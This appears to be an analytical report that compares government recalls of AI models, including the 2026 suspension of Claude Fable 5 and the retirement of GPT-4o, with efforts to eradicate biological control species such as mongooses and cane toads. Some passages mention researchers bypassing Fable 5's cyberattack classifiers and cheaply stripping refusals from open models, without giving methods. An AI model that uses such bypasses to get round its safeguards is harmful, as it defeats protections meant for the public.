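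Three years of delay let the squirrels escape eradication, but for a model a few days could be enough. Users had copied WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it about a day after release. If a court suspended a takedown order for a week to hear the developer's objections, the developer might lose the case and the model would still be beyond recall. The alternative is to take the file down first and hold the hearing afterwards. The developer can easily put the file back if the order was wrong, but this approach lets officials silence a publisher on weak evidence.

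### Who can order a recall in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, explicitly empowers officials to seek a recall. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

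For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the European Commission. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office can first try to reach an agreement with the provider. A provider that refuses a request can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations.

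These powers can do a lot against a hosted model but much less against an open-weight one. A legal recall has to aim at ending use, but it does not have to succeed. The developer of a downloaded model could take down its page, write to known customers and do everything the Commission asked while thousands of copies kept running. The Act defines recall for AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, but not for models alone. Someone who runs a model at home as a hobby is not a deployer.

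Another gap is that someone who modifies a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests would not normally have a provider's duties. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

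National authorities can act against businesses further down the chain. If an AI system breaks the rules, they can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. This could stop a company from offering a chatbot built on a recalled model, provided the authority knew which model the chatbot used.

### Who can order a recall in the United States

The United States has no comparable law. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that the most capable open-weight models could not have met its requirements, because a developer cannot patch copies that other people hold or enforce safeguards on them. The final text made one concession to this problem by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies and derivatives that the developer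 controlled.

The US government could instead restrict where a model is used. The House committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny. Such a ban would give companies that want government contracts a reason to comply, but a food delivery firm with no federal business could ignore it.

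Export rules work only while the weights are still in the country and under the developer's control, as those of Claude Fable 5 were when the June 2026 export order forced Anthropic to disable the model. American export regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can already download. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and it dropped the rule four months later.

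Rules on foreign technology are more relevant to Chinese models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used such rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software, though Americans who already had the software could legally keep using it. This withdrawal had some force because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without them.

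Any American ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later another appeals court upheld an order that kept a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, since nobody can learn much from reading billions of numbers. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

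The reason for a recall would probably matter a great deal in court. An order against a model because it can build cyberattacks concerns what the model does. But the first risk that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) alleged in its letter to Airbnb was that Chinese models manipulate and suppress information, and a ban on those grounds would look much more like censorship. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. The Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, but it relied on the danger that China would collect users' data. That argument is weaker for a model that users run on their own servers.

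None of these powers can remove a private copy in a country whose government refuses to help. Europe can fine only companies that do business there, and a procurement ban affects only those who want a contract. The committees found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). American and European officials could not enforce an order to delete those copies or check whether they had been deleted.

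### What it costs to replace a model

Companies that have built a model into their business will resist a recall even if they accept the reasons for it. The chairmen of the two committees compare Chinese open-weight models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, which covered about 40% of the approved claims, and added the rest only in December 2024.

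Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has said it prefers Qwen to American alternatives because it is "fast and cheap". If a recall forced Airbnb to switch, the company would have to customise and test another model and might then pay more to run it. The choice of replacements is also limited, since the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

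*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. Their own evidence gives little support for a cost that high. DoorDash told them that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Changing a model mainly requires software work and testing, rather than physical work at remote sites. The chairmen have better support for their claim that the models are hard to find in the first place.

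Huawei's customers needed spare parts and updates from the company, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms or goes out of business. American users could therefore keep using the models they have if Beijing restricted access to newer ones, which it has reportedly considered. For the same reason, a government cannot end a model's use by cutting users off from the developer.

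Paying companies to switch might help with detection as well as cost, because a company would have to declare where it had been using the model to get the money. Some might install a cheap model just to claim the payment, so the scheme should cover only systems that were running before the government announced it. Companies would still have little reason to report copies they were not using.

### The users who got GPT-4o back

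A developer may be unable to retire a popular model when it wants to, even if it controls the servers. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the previous default, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around the older model, and others treated it as a friend and found its successor cold. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and the company did so within a week.

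OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it could restore the model when users objected without admitting that this put anyone in danger. Later that year, several families sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. The warmth that made some users fight for the model may also have helped make it harmful to others. OpenAI disputed the claims and kept the model available to paying users while the cases continued.

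At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, with about two weeks' notice, but initially kept it available to software developers. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. That 0.1% could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, but the group was much smaller than in August, and the newer models had improved.

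Waiting for demand to fall made GPT-4o easier to retire, much as obsolescence would make a model easier to recall. But a developer that has found a serious danger may not be able to wait six months. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have kept running their own copies without having to persuade OpenAI.

### The case for leaving open models alone

Many people who use open weights have good reasons to want them to stay available. Researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat an experiment years later on the same model, which a hosted service may no longer offer. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Small companies can build products without paying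 a competitor, though Nobel and colleagues also warn that large firms can use openness to entrench their own power. Security teams can test attacks and defences on an isolated network. A broad recall would take these uses away, and the people who complied would mostly be responsible users.

A common argument against restricting open models is that only marginal risk should count, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing software and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in a 2024 paper and found that most studies of the dangers of open models had not applied it. For example, criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. Criminals were already writing phishing emails, so the tool's marginal risk in phishing depends on how many more people they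 deceived with its help. In July 2024 the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended closer monitoring.

The test is sensible, but it can go wrong when people apply it to one model at a time. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes, and the total increase may still be large. The result also depends on which existing tools people include. A model may greatly increase what a teenager can do even if it adds little for a professional hacker.

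The argument became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with strong coding abilities. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so Huang had a commercial interest in their use. On 27 July, technology companies published a letter on open-weight models. In reply, CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) criticised the letter for not mentioning China.

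CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wants the government to collect more evidence about them, and notes that one DeepSeek model complied with every request government testers made for help with hacking and online scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of those requests. CNAS thinks the most durable answer is to weaken China's AI developers directly. That might reduce the number of dangerous models released in future, but it would not affect copies of Kimi K3 or other models that people have already downloaded.

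Marginal risk is more useful for deciding when a recall is worthwhile than whether one is ever justified. Removing GLM-5.3 would have made the most difference in August 2026, while no other downloadable model could match it at cyberattacks. The case for a recall is therefore strongest in the first weeks after release, but that is also when the public has seen the least evidence of harm and a government would find the order hardest to justify.

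## Attempts to undo biological control releases

Biological control is the practice of releasing one species to reduce another, and people have often waited too long for evidence that a release was doing harm. By the time biologists could show that a released toad or snail was killing native animals, it had usually spread too far to remove.

Biological control releases are the closest biological match to the release of an open-weight model. People chose a species for something it could do, shipped or bred it, and released it to benefit farmers or residents, who then often carried it further. Most invasive species, by contrast, stowed away or escaped, as Britain's coypus did. The permanence of biological control was part of its appeal. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, point out that a released species is risky because it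 reproduces and spreads by itself, but that this also saves people from having to fight the pest every year. Many users of open models likewise value weights that nobody can take back.

The analogy is weaker on the cause of harm. A released animal usually does harm by eating species it was not meant to control, whereas the most worrying models are dangerous because people might choose to do harm with them.

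### Mongooses on Amami Ōshima

Japan needed 45 years to undo the release of about 30 small Indian mongooses on Amami Ōshima, a forested island of 712 square kilometres. People brought them from Okinawa in 1979 to kill the habu, a venomous snake, and the rats that ate sugar cane. Mongooses had been on Okinawa since 1910, with very little effect on its snakes or rats, according to Amami Wildlife Centre's *Conservation of the nature on Amami-Oshima Island*. Mongooses hunt by day, while habu and black rats are active at night. On Amami the mongooses ate rabbits, frogs and ground-nesting birds, many of them found on only a few islands. *Evaluating the "recovery level" of endangered species without prior information* describes declines in seven native vertebrates near the release site.

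Ishii (石井, 2025) recounts in *根絶を達成した奄美大島マングース防除事業について* that residents began to complain about damage to crops and poultry around 1990, and that naturalists were warning of harm to wildlife a year later. If the population had grown at a steady rate since 1979, there would have been roughly 550 mongooses in 1990. Local governments started trapping in 1993 to protect farms, but the national government did not begin an eradication project until 2000. By then there were about 6,000 mongooses, and that year's young may have raised the total to a peak of 10,000.

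The project first paid residents a bounty for each mongoose. Mongoose numbers fell, but their range kept growing because bounty hunters worked mostly along roads and caught too few animals deep in the forest. In 2005 the Environment Ministry replaced the bounty hunters with a full-time team, the Amami Mongoose Busters, which covered almost the whole island with more than 30,000 traps and 300 automatic cameras. The team logged more than two million trap-days (one trap set for one night) every year from 2008 to 2020.

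Traps alone did not catch the last mongooses. The team started training dogs in 2007 to track them by scent, and by 2019 had 13 dogs and eight handlers. In 2016 staff found a small group living under rockfall nets on a roadside slope, where neither traps nor dogs worked well. They put out poison there in 2017 and 2018, and the cameras recorded no more mongooses in the area. In April 2018 a trap elsewhere on the island caught a male, the last of more than 32,000 mongooses.

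The team kept searching for almost six more years. The Ministry of the Environment's *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024) gives two statistical estimates of the probability that no mongoose was left, 99.7% and 98.9%, each from a different model. The ministry declared the species eradicated on 3 September 2024.

Eradicating mongooses from Amami Oshima cost ¥3.57 billion from 2000 to 2024, about $25 million at the exchange rate of the time. That paid for 820 person-years of salaried work, besides the bounty hunters' part-time work. These figures come from the Ministry of the Environment's Japanese presentation for the announcement, *奄美大島でマングースを根絶したことの意義* (2024). The project spent roughly 40% of the total from 2014 to 2020, about ¥200 million a year, when few or no mongooses were left.

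### Why it worked on Amami

Amami eventually met all six of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions. A government survey in the late 1990s estimated that the mongooses were increasing by 40% a year. At that rate, trappers had to remove only about 29% of them each year to shrink the population. The sea kept new mongooses out, but one could still arrive in cargo from Okinawa, so the ministry has kept cameras and dogs on the island.

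The bounty system did not meet the condition that every animal must be at risk. The Busters met it by trapping the forest and then laying poison on the slope that traps could not cover. Cameras and dogs let them detect mongooses at very low numbers. A law passed in 2004 gave the ministry clear authority over invasive species. Kubo and Mameno conclude in *Mongoose eradication achieved on Japanese World Heritage island* that the social benefits outweighed the costs. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Protection efforts complete for 2 rare bird species in Japan's Nansei islands* (2026) reports that the ministry had feared losing several species found nowhere else, and that in 2026 it ended its protection programmes for two rare birds because they had recovered.

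Ishii adds that the mongoose eradication succeeded partly because a single organisation made the decisions, had enough money, and kept changing its methods as results came in. It also accepted that its traps would accidentally kill some native animals, because mongooses were killing far more. Anyone recalling a model would similarly have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

By the 1990s, nobody on Amami had much reason to want mongooses, because they had failed to control the snakes they were released to kill. The eradication project therefore did not take a useful animal away from anyone. Most AI models that a government might want to recall, however, would still be working well for their users.

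### Cats on Marion Island and moths on two Mexican islands

South Africa also reversed a release, on Marion Island in the Southern Ocean. In 1949 the staff of a weather station brought five cats to deal with mice. The cats' descendants went wild and ate about 450,000 burrowing seabirds a year, by an estimate from the mid-1970s. There were about 3,400 cats by 1977, when scientists released the virus that causes feline distemper as a second biological control agent. The virus killed most of the cats, and hunters and trappers had to remove the rest. This took 14,725 person-hours, according to *In 1949, five cats were put ashore on sub-Antarctic Marion Island* (2026), and trappers caught the last cat in 1991. The mice are still there and have since begun to attack albatrosses.

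Mexico succeeded against the cactus moth, whose caterpillars eat prickly pears from the inside. The moth comes from Argentina and is famous for its 1926 release in Australia, where vast thickets of prickly pear collapsed within about a decade. Australia has no native prickly pears for the moth to attack (Hoddle 2003), but the Americas have about 200 species. In 1957 officials released the moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, where ranchers regarded even the native cacti as weeds.

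The moth reached Isla Mujeres, off Mexico's Caribbean coast, in 2006 and nearby Isla Contoy in 2007. Mexicans eat prickly pear and grow it commercially, and it appears on the national flag, so the government had strong reasons to act quickly. Workers searched both islands, destroyed infested plants, and eliminated the moth there by 2009. Mexico removed two small outlying populations but did not undo the release, because the moth still lives on other Caribbean islands.

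### Releases that nobody has undone

People found the same moth in the Florida Keys in 1989, 32 years after its release on Nevis. It may have flown there or arrived on imported plants. It soon attacked one of the rarest cacti in the United States. Suckling and Sforza rated the damage to this cactus as massive, the top of their five-point scale, and thought the cactus might die out without help. By 2018 the moth had spread north to South Carolina and west to Texas. American officials tried to stop it along the Gulf coast by removing infested plants and releasing sterile moths, but it got past them.

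Australia's best-known failure is the cane toad. In June 1935 an entomologist with Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations brought about 100 toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane. By August the toads had bred, and the bureau released 2,400 near Gordonvale. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* states that the bureau had not studied how the toads might affect the environment or even whether they would eat the beetles. Even so, The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that the release met quarantine rules and had the support of Australia's leading scientific body.

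Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal health authorities banned further releases in December 1935, but growers and the bureau lobbied Queensland's government, which pressed the prime minister. He lifted the ban in September 1936, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, and people released toads throughout Queensland's cane districts. The ban was equivalent to withdrawing a model. It prohibited further releases for nine months, during which the toads already released kept breeding.

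By 1975 zoologists had collected reports of native snakes, lizards and quolls (cat-sized marsupial predators) dying after they ate poisonous cane toads. The toads occupied about a third of Queensland at the time, and by 1980 there were more than five million, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Invasion of the Cane Toad in Australia*. They have since crossed the tropical north into Western Australia. The Australian Government has spent at least $11 million since 1986 looking for a way to control them over large areas, but has not found one. The government says there is no scientific evidence that the toads have made any species extinct, though northern quolls have declined badly.

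Australians can still remove cane toads that turn up far from the main population. In November 2026, somebody reported one near a wetland in Adelaide, well outside the toads' range, and searchers found and removed it. The Queenslander's *Cane toad's removal a 'huge relief' for southern state* (2026) describes it as a hitchhiker, meaning it had probably come with a vehicle or cargo.

The rosy wolfsnail did more damage than the toad, and faster. Officials released this predatory snail from the southeastern United States on many Pacific islands to eat the giant African snail, a crop pest, but it preferred smaller prey. Agricultural officials released it on Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977. By 1984 biologists were reporting that it was spreading by more than a kilometre a year and that the island's native tree snails were vanishing as it advanced. By 1987 none of the seven species was left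 in the wild. Zoos had kept several of them alive and have since returned some to the island.

Nobody is known to have eradicated the wolfsnail from an island. The obstacle is the lack of a trap or bait that catches every wolfsnail while sparing native snails, rather than the size of the islands. Moorea, for example, covers only about 130 square kilometres, less than a fifth of Amami's area.

In 1884, with strong political support, New Zealand's government began importing stoats to kill the rabbits that were ruining sheep pasture, although ornithologists warned that the stoats would also kill birds. By 1894 the damage was clear enough that the government paid a caretaker, Richard Henry, to move kākāpō and kiwi to Resolution Island to protect them from stoats, but by 1900 a stoat had swum there. Stoats still kept some legal protection until 1936.

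Conservation workers have since eradicated stoats from some smaller islands, but not from either main island. In 2016 the New Zealand government set a goal of removing stoats, rats and possums from the whole country by 2050, under a programme called Predator Free 2050. In 2025 it closed the company that funded much of the work, and the Department of Conservation took over. The government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) reports more than 20 large projects and announces the first attempt to eliminate predators from part of mainland Auckland.

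Most of the programme's work on the mainland is still suppression. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) says the department plans to control predators on one million hectares in 2026–27, or 12% of the land it manages for conservation, in its largest programme so far. The increase is partly a response to the trillions of seeds that the South Island's beech forests dropped in 2026. The seeds feed rats, which feed stoats, and both breed faster, so trappers have to catch more just to keep numbers level. With 24 years left, nationwide eradication looks unlikely without a new method.

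The tamarisk beetle caused harm by doing what people had released it to do, which was to strip the leaves from tamarisk, an Asian shrub that has taken over riverbanks in the American West. The US Department of Agriculture began releasing the beetle in 2001. The department had agreed to keep it well away from the breeding areas of the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird that had started nesting in tamarisk where native willows had disappeared.

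In 2006 local officials in Utah brought beetles to the Virgin River to control tamarisk, an invasive shrub. Two years later the beetles were stripping the leaves from tamarisks where flycatchers nested. Environmental groups sued, and in June 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ended the programme and stopped issuing permits to move beetles between states. The department could revoke its permits but had no way to collect the beetles, which have since spread along the Colorado River and further into Arizona.

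### What separates the reversals from the rest

| Species and place | Released | Time until people recognised the harm | Spread by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongoose, Amami Ōshima | 1979 | About 11 years | Probably several hundred animals | Eradicated; last one caught in 2018 |
| Cat, Marion Island | 1949 | About 25 years | More than 2,000 cats | Eradicated in 1991 |
| Cactus moth, two Mexican islands | Arrived 2006–07 | None; already a known pest | Parts of two small islands | Eradicated by 2009 |
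| Cactus moth, United States | 1957, on Nevis | 32 years | Several Caribbean islands and the Florida Keys | Established from South Carolina to Texas |
| Cane toad, Australia | 1935 | About 40 years | A third of Queensland | Established and still spreading |
| Rosy wolfsnail, Moorea | 1977 | About 7 years | Much of the island | Native tree snails lost from the wild; wolfsnail remains |
| Stoat, New Zealand | 1884 | About 10 years | Much of the South Island | Cleared from some smaller islands; suppressed in parts of the mainland |
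| Tamarisk beetle, United States | 2001 | About 7 years | Several western states | Releases ended in 2010; still spreading |

The recognition dates are approximate, because in several cases somebody gave a warning long before most officials accepted it.

Across all eight cases, eradication succeeded only where the species occupied a limited area that outsiders rarely reached and people had methods that could kill every individual. Moorea is a small island, but people had no method that could kill every wolfsnail there, so living on an island is not enough. New Zealand has such methods for stoats, but they have worked only in limited areas. Early recognition does not explain the outcomes, since people noticed the wolfsnail's effects on Moorea sooner than the cats' effects on Marion, yet only the cats were eradicated.

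Eight cases are too few to establish a rule. There are 56 ways to pick three cases out of eight, so if a trait had no effect on the outcome and happened to belong to three cases, the chance that they would be exactly the three successes is 1 in 56, or about 2%. But there are many traits to choose from, such as area, breeding rate, diet, funding and public support. Someone who tried ten unrelated traits of this kind would have about a one-in-six chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The cases are also not a random sample, since most are famous and the cactus moth appears twice.

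The two conditions are more credible than this calculation implies, because they come from Bomford and O'Brien's list and not from these eight cases. The cases are therefore a small independent check, and their results fit the conditions.

Mongooses allow a better comparison because people introduced the same species to many places. Between the 1870s and the 1910s, people took them to 64 islands and six other regions, mostly to protect sugar cane from rats. The ministry lists ten islands where mongooses are now gone, including Amami. On at least three of these, people removed only one or a few animals. Before Amami, the largest island where a planned campaign had removed an established population was Fajou, off Guadeloupe, which covers just over one square kilometre and had 76 mongooses.

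For decades, it would have been reasonable to conclude that people could remove mongooses only from tiny islands. Then they were eradicated from Amami, which has about 620 times the area of the largest island cleared before it. So a lack of precedents does not prove that recalling an AI model is impossible. But the Amami eradication took a quarter of a century of paid work on an island with a clear boundary, and most places with mongooses have never attempted anything similar.

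An open-weight model rarely meets either condition, though a model that only a few organisations can run comes closer to the Amami case, especially if those organisations are all in countries whose governments cooperate.

### How often biological control causes serious harm

Most biological control releases do no known serious harm. Suckling and Sforza reviewed 512 species released against weeds worldwide up to 2012, and counted harm as significant if it reduced the population of a plant other than the target. Only four species (0.8%) had done this. Another 39 sometimes fed on other plants without reducing their populations, and the remaining 469 had no recorded effect on other plants.

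The four harmful species were the cactus moth and three weevils that attack thistles, and they damaged close relatives of their target plants. The harm was predictable. Before the worst of the weevils was released in North America in the 1960s, scientists checked that it was safe for crops but gave little weight to native thistles, which few people valued at the time. Suckling and Sforza believe regulators would not permit such releases today.

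The true rate may be higher than 0.8% for three reasons. First, researchers often do not look for harm. *Exotic biological control agents* (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, 2016) describes an apparent lack of monitoring after releases of species that attack insects, and the same may be true of species released against weeds. Suckling and Sforza reply that people would probably have noticed a plant population collapsing, which seems fair for common plants but less so for rare ones.

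Second, many released species die out before they can do any harm. Messing and Wright report that only about one biological control attempt in three establishes a new species. If that held for the 512, about 170 would have established, and the four harmful species would be 2.3% of them. That rate is probably too high, since species released against weeds tend to establish more often than average.

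The third reason is that the review's main figure covers only direct damage to plants. It excludes the tamarisk beetle, which eats tamarisk but harms a bird. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity since 1985* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) lists competition and interbreeding with native insects among the other ways that species released against insects could do harm.

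Serious harm would still be the exception even if the rate were several times higher. The benefits can also be large. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that the main weed programmes in the United States brought a net gain of more than $180 million a year. Successful weed control attracts less attention than cane toads, so a list of famous releases gives a misleading picture of biological control.

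Nearly all the species in the review were insects or mites that eat one plant or a few related ones, so the 0.8% figure does not apply to the toad, mongoose, stoat, cat or wolfsnail. These five are predators that eat a wide range of animals, and there seems to be no comparable count of how often releasing such predators went wrong. Biologists now mostly avoid using them.

A general-purpose AI model is more like the broad predators, because people can use it in many ways its developer did not plan. Its effects are therefore harder to predict from a few tests, but that does not show how often such models cause harm. Very few models on Hugging Face have given anyone a reason to want a recall. As with biological control, reversal is considered for only a few releases, but a low average rate of harm is not reassuring if one of them is very dangerous.

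### How long harm takes to recognise

In the seven releases in the table, people took about 7 to 40 years to recognise the harm, with a median of 11. The known delays for AI models are much shorter. Stanford researchers found the links to abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data about 14 months after Runway released version 1.5. Z.ai already knew that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking when it published the weights.

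But models also spread much faster. On Amami, the mongoose population grew about eighteenfold in the 11 years before anyone complained. A model with a million downloads a month passes 18 downloads in under a minute. Even if only one download in a hundred went to a new holder, the model would have 18 holders in less than two hours. So people recognise a model's harm perhaps ten times sooner than a mongoose's, but the model reaches eighteenfold growth tens of thousands of times sooner or more.

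A government can't rely on waiting for an AI model to cause harm and then recalling it. Amami's residents noticed the damage while the mongooses still occupied a small part of the island, and the authorities could delay a serious effort for another decade without losing the chance to eradicate them. Microsoft, by contrast, lost control of WizardLM-2 within about a day of releasing it.

Predictions can warn of harm before anyone observes it, if testers look for the right dangers before release. Froggatt's warning led to a ban within four months of the first toad release, decades before zoologists had documented the harm. But predictions are also easier to dismiss than observations, and Froggatt's forecast had to compete with a beetle problem that growers could already see in their fields.

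## Recalling a model that its developer still hosts

A government that acts late can still stop a model if the developer never gave out the weights. Users can reach a hosted model only by sending requests to a server, so they can't use it once the server refuses those requests.

A hosted model is like a captive population, such as the animals in a zoo. A keeper knows where the animals are and can act on all of them at once, however many people visit. Similarly, a hosted model may have hundreds of millions of users while its weights are held only in a few companies' data centres. Finding every copy is therefore fairly easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding to recall the model.

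### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to involve help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence.

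By that Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with senior officials, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

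The order let Americans keep using both models. But it took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality.

The programmer Simon Willison still had access at 9:01 pm and began sending Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records a normal reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error came with a message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Other users may have lost the model somewhat earlier or later, since Willison tested only his own access by one route. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which also offered Fable 5, suspended it on the same day,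 according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

No eradication campaign has worked nearly this fast, but the suspension was also a much smaller task. Anthropic kept the weights, which nobody had ordered it to delete. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Shutting off a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be no harder technically, but it would do far more damage and meet more resistance.

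### How access returned

Anthropic took five hours to shut the models off and 19 days to bring Fable 5 back. Its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) adds that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

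On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a new evaluation of their "diversion risks" (the risks of the models reaching people who are not supposed to have them), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day.

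Access returned less smoothly on other companies' clouds, where Anthropic had promised only to restore it as quickly as possible. When a tester at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried three routes to Fable 5 on Bedrock on 1 July, one worked and two returned errors. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that cloud customers in general regained access soon after that date.

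According to Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, the model had not changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often, especially in coding and debugging, and within days some users complained that the model had become worse.

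Anthropic could change what every user was able to do with Fable 5 by changing one system that sat in front of it, but a developer can't repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model this way. Because the developer of a hosted model can respond to a flaw without ending the model's use, it may need a full recall less often.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The administration feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a second concern within the administration, that Chinese developers might gain access to the model and copy its abilities.

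Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had dismissed the security bypass as minor and refused to fix it. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Sacks accuses the company of putting its consumer product before safety. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. The source also said Anthropic had earlier cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

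Anthropic objected mainly that the finding, a narrow bypass, was too small to justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", as it put it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

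Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 had found vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The marginal-risk argument applies to the exploited flaw because every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in the result of its own tests, but some outside evidence supports it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The government also dropped the controls once a classifier blocked that one technique, which suggests it no longer thought the underlying danger was much wider. On the public evidence,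 the order looks disproportionate as a response to the bypass. Anthropic's tests do not address the concern about China, though, because that depends on who was using the model and what they could learn from it.

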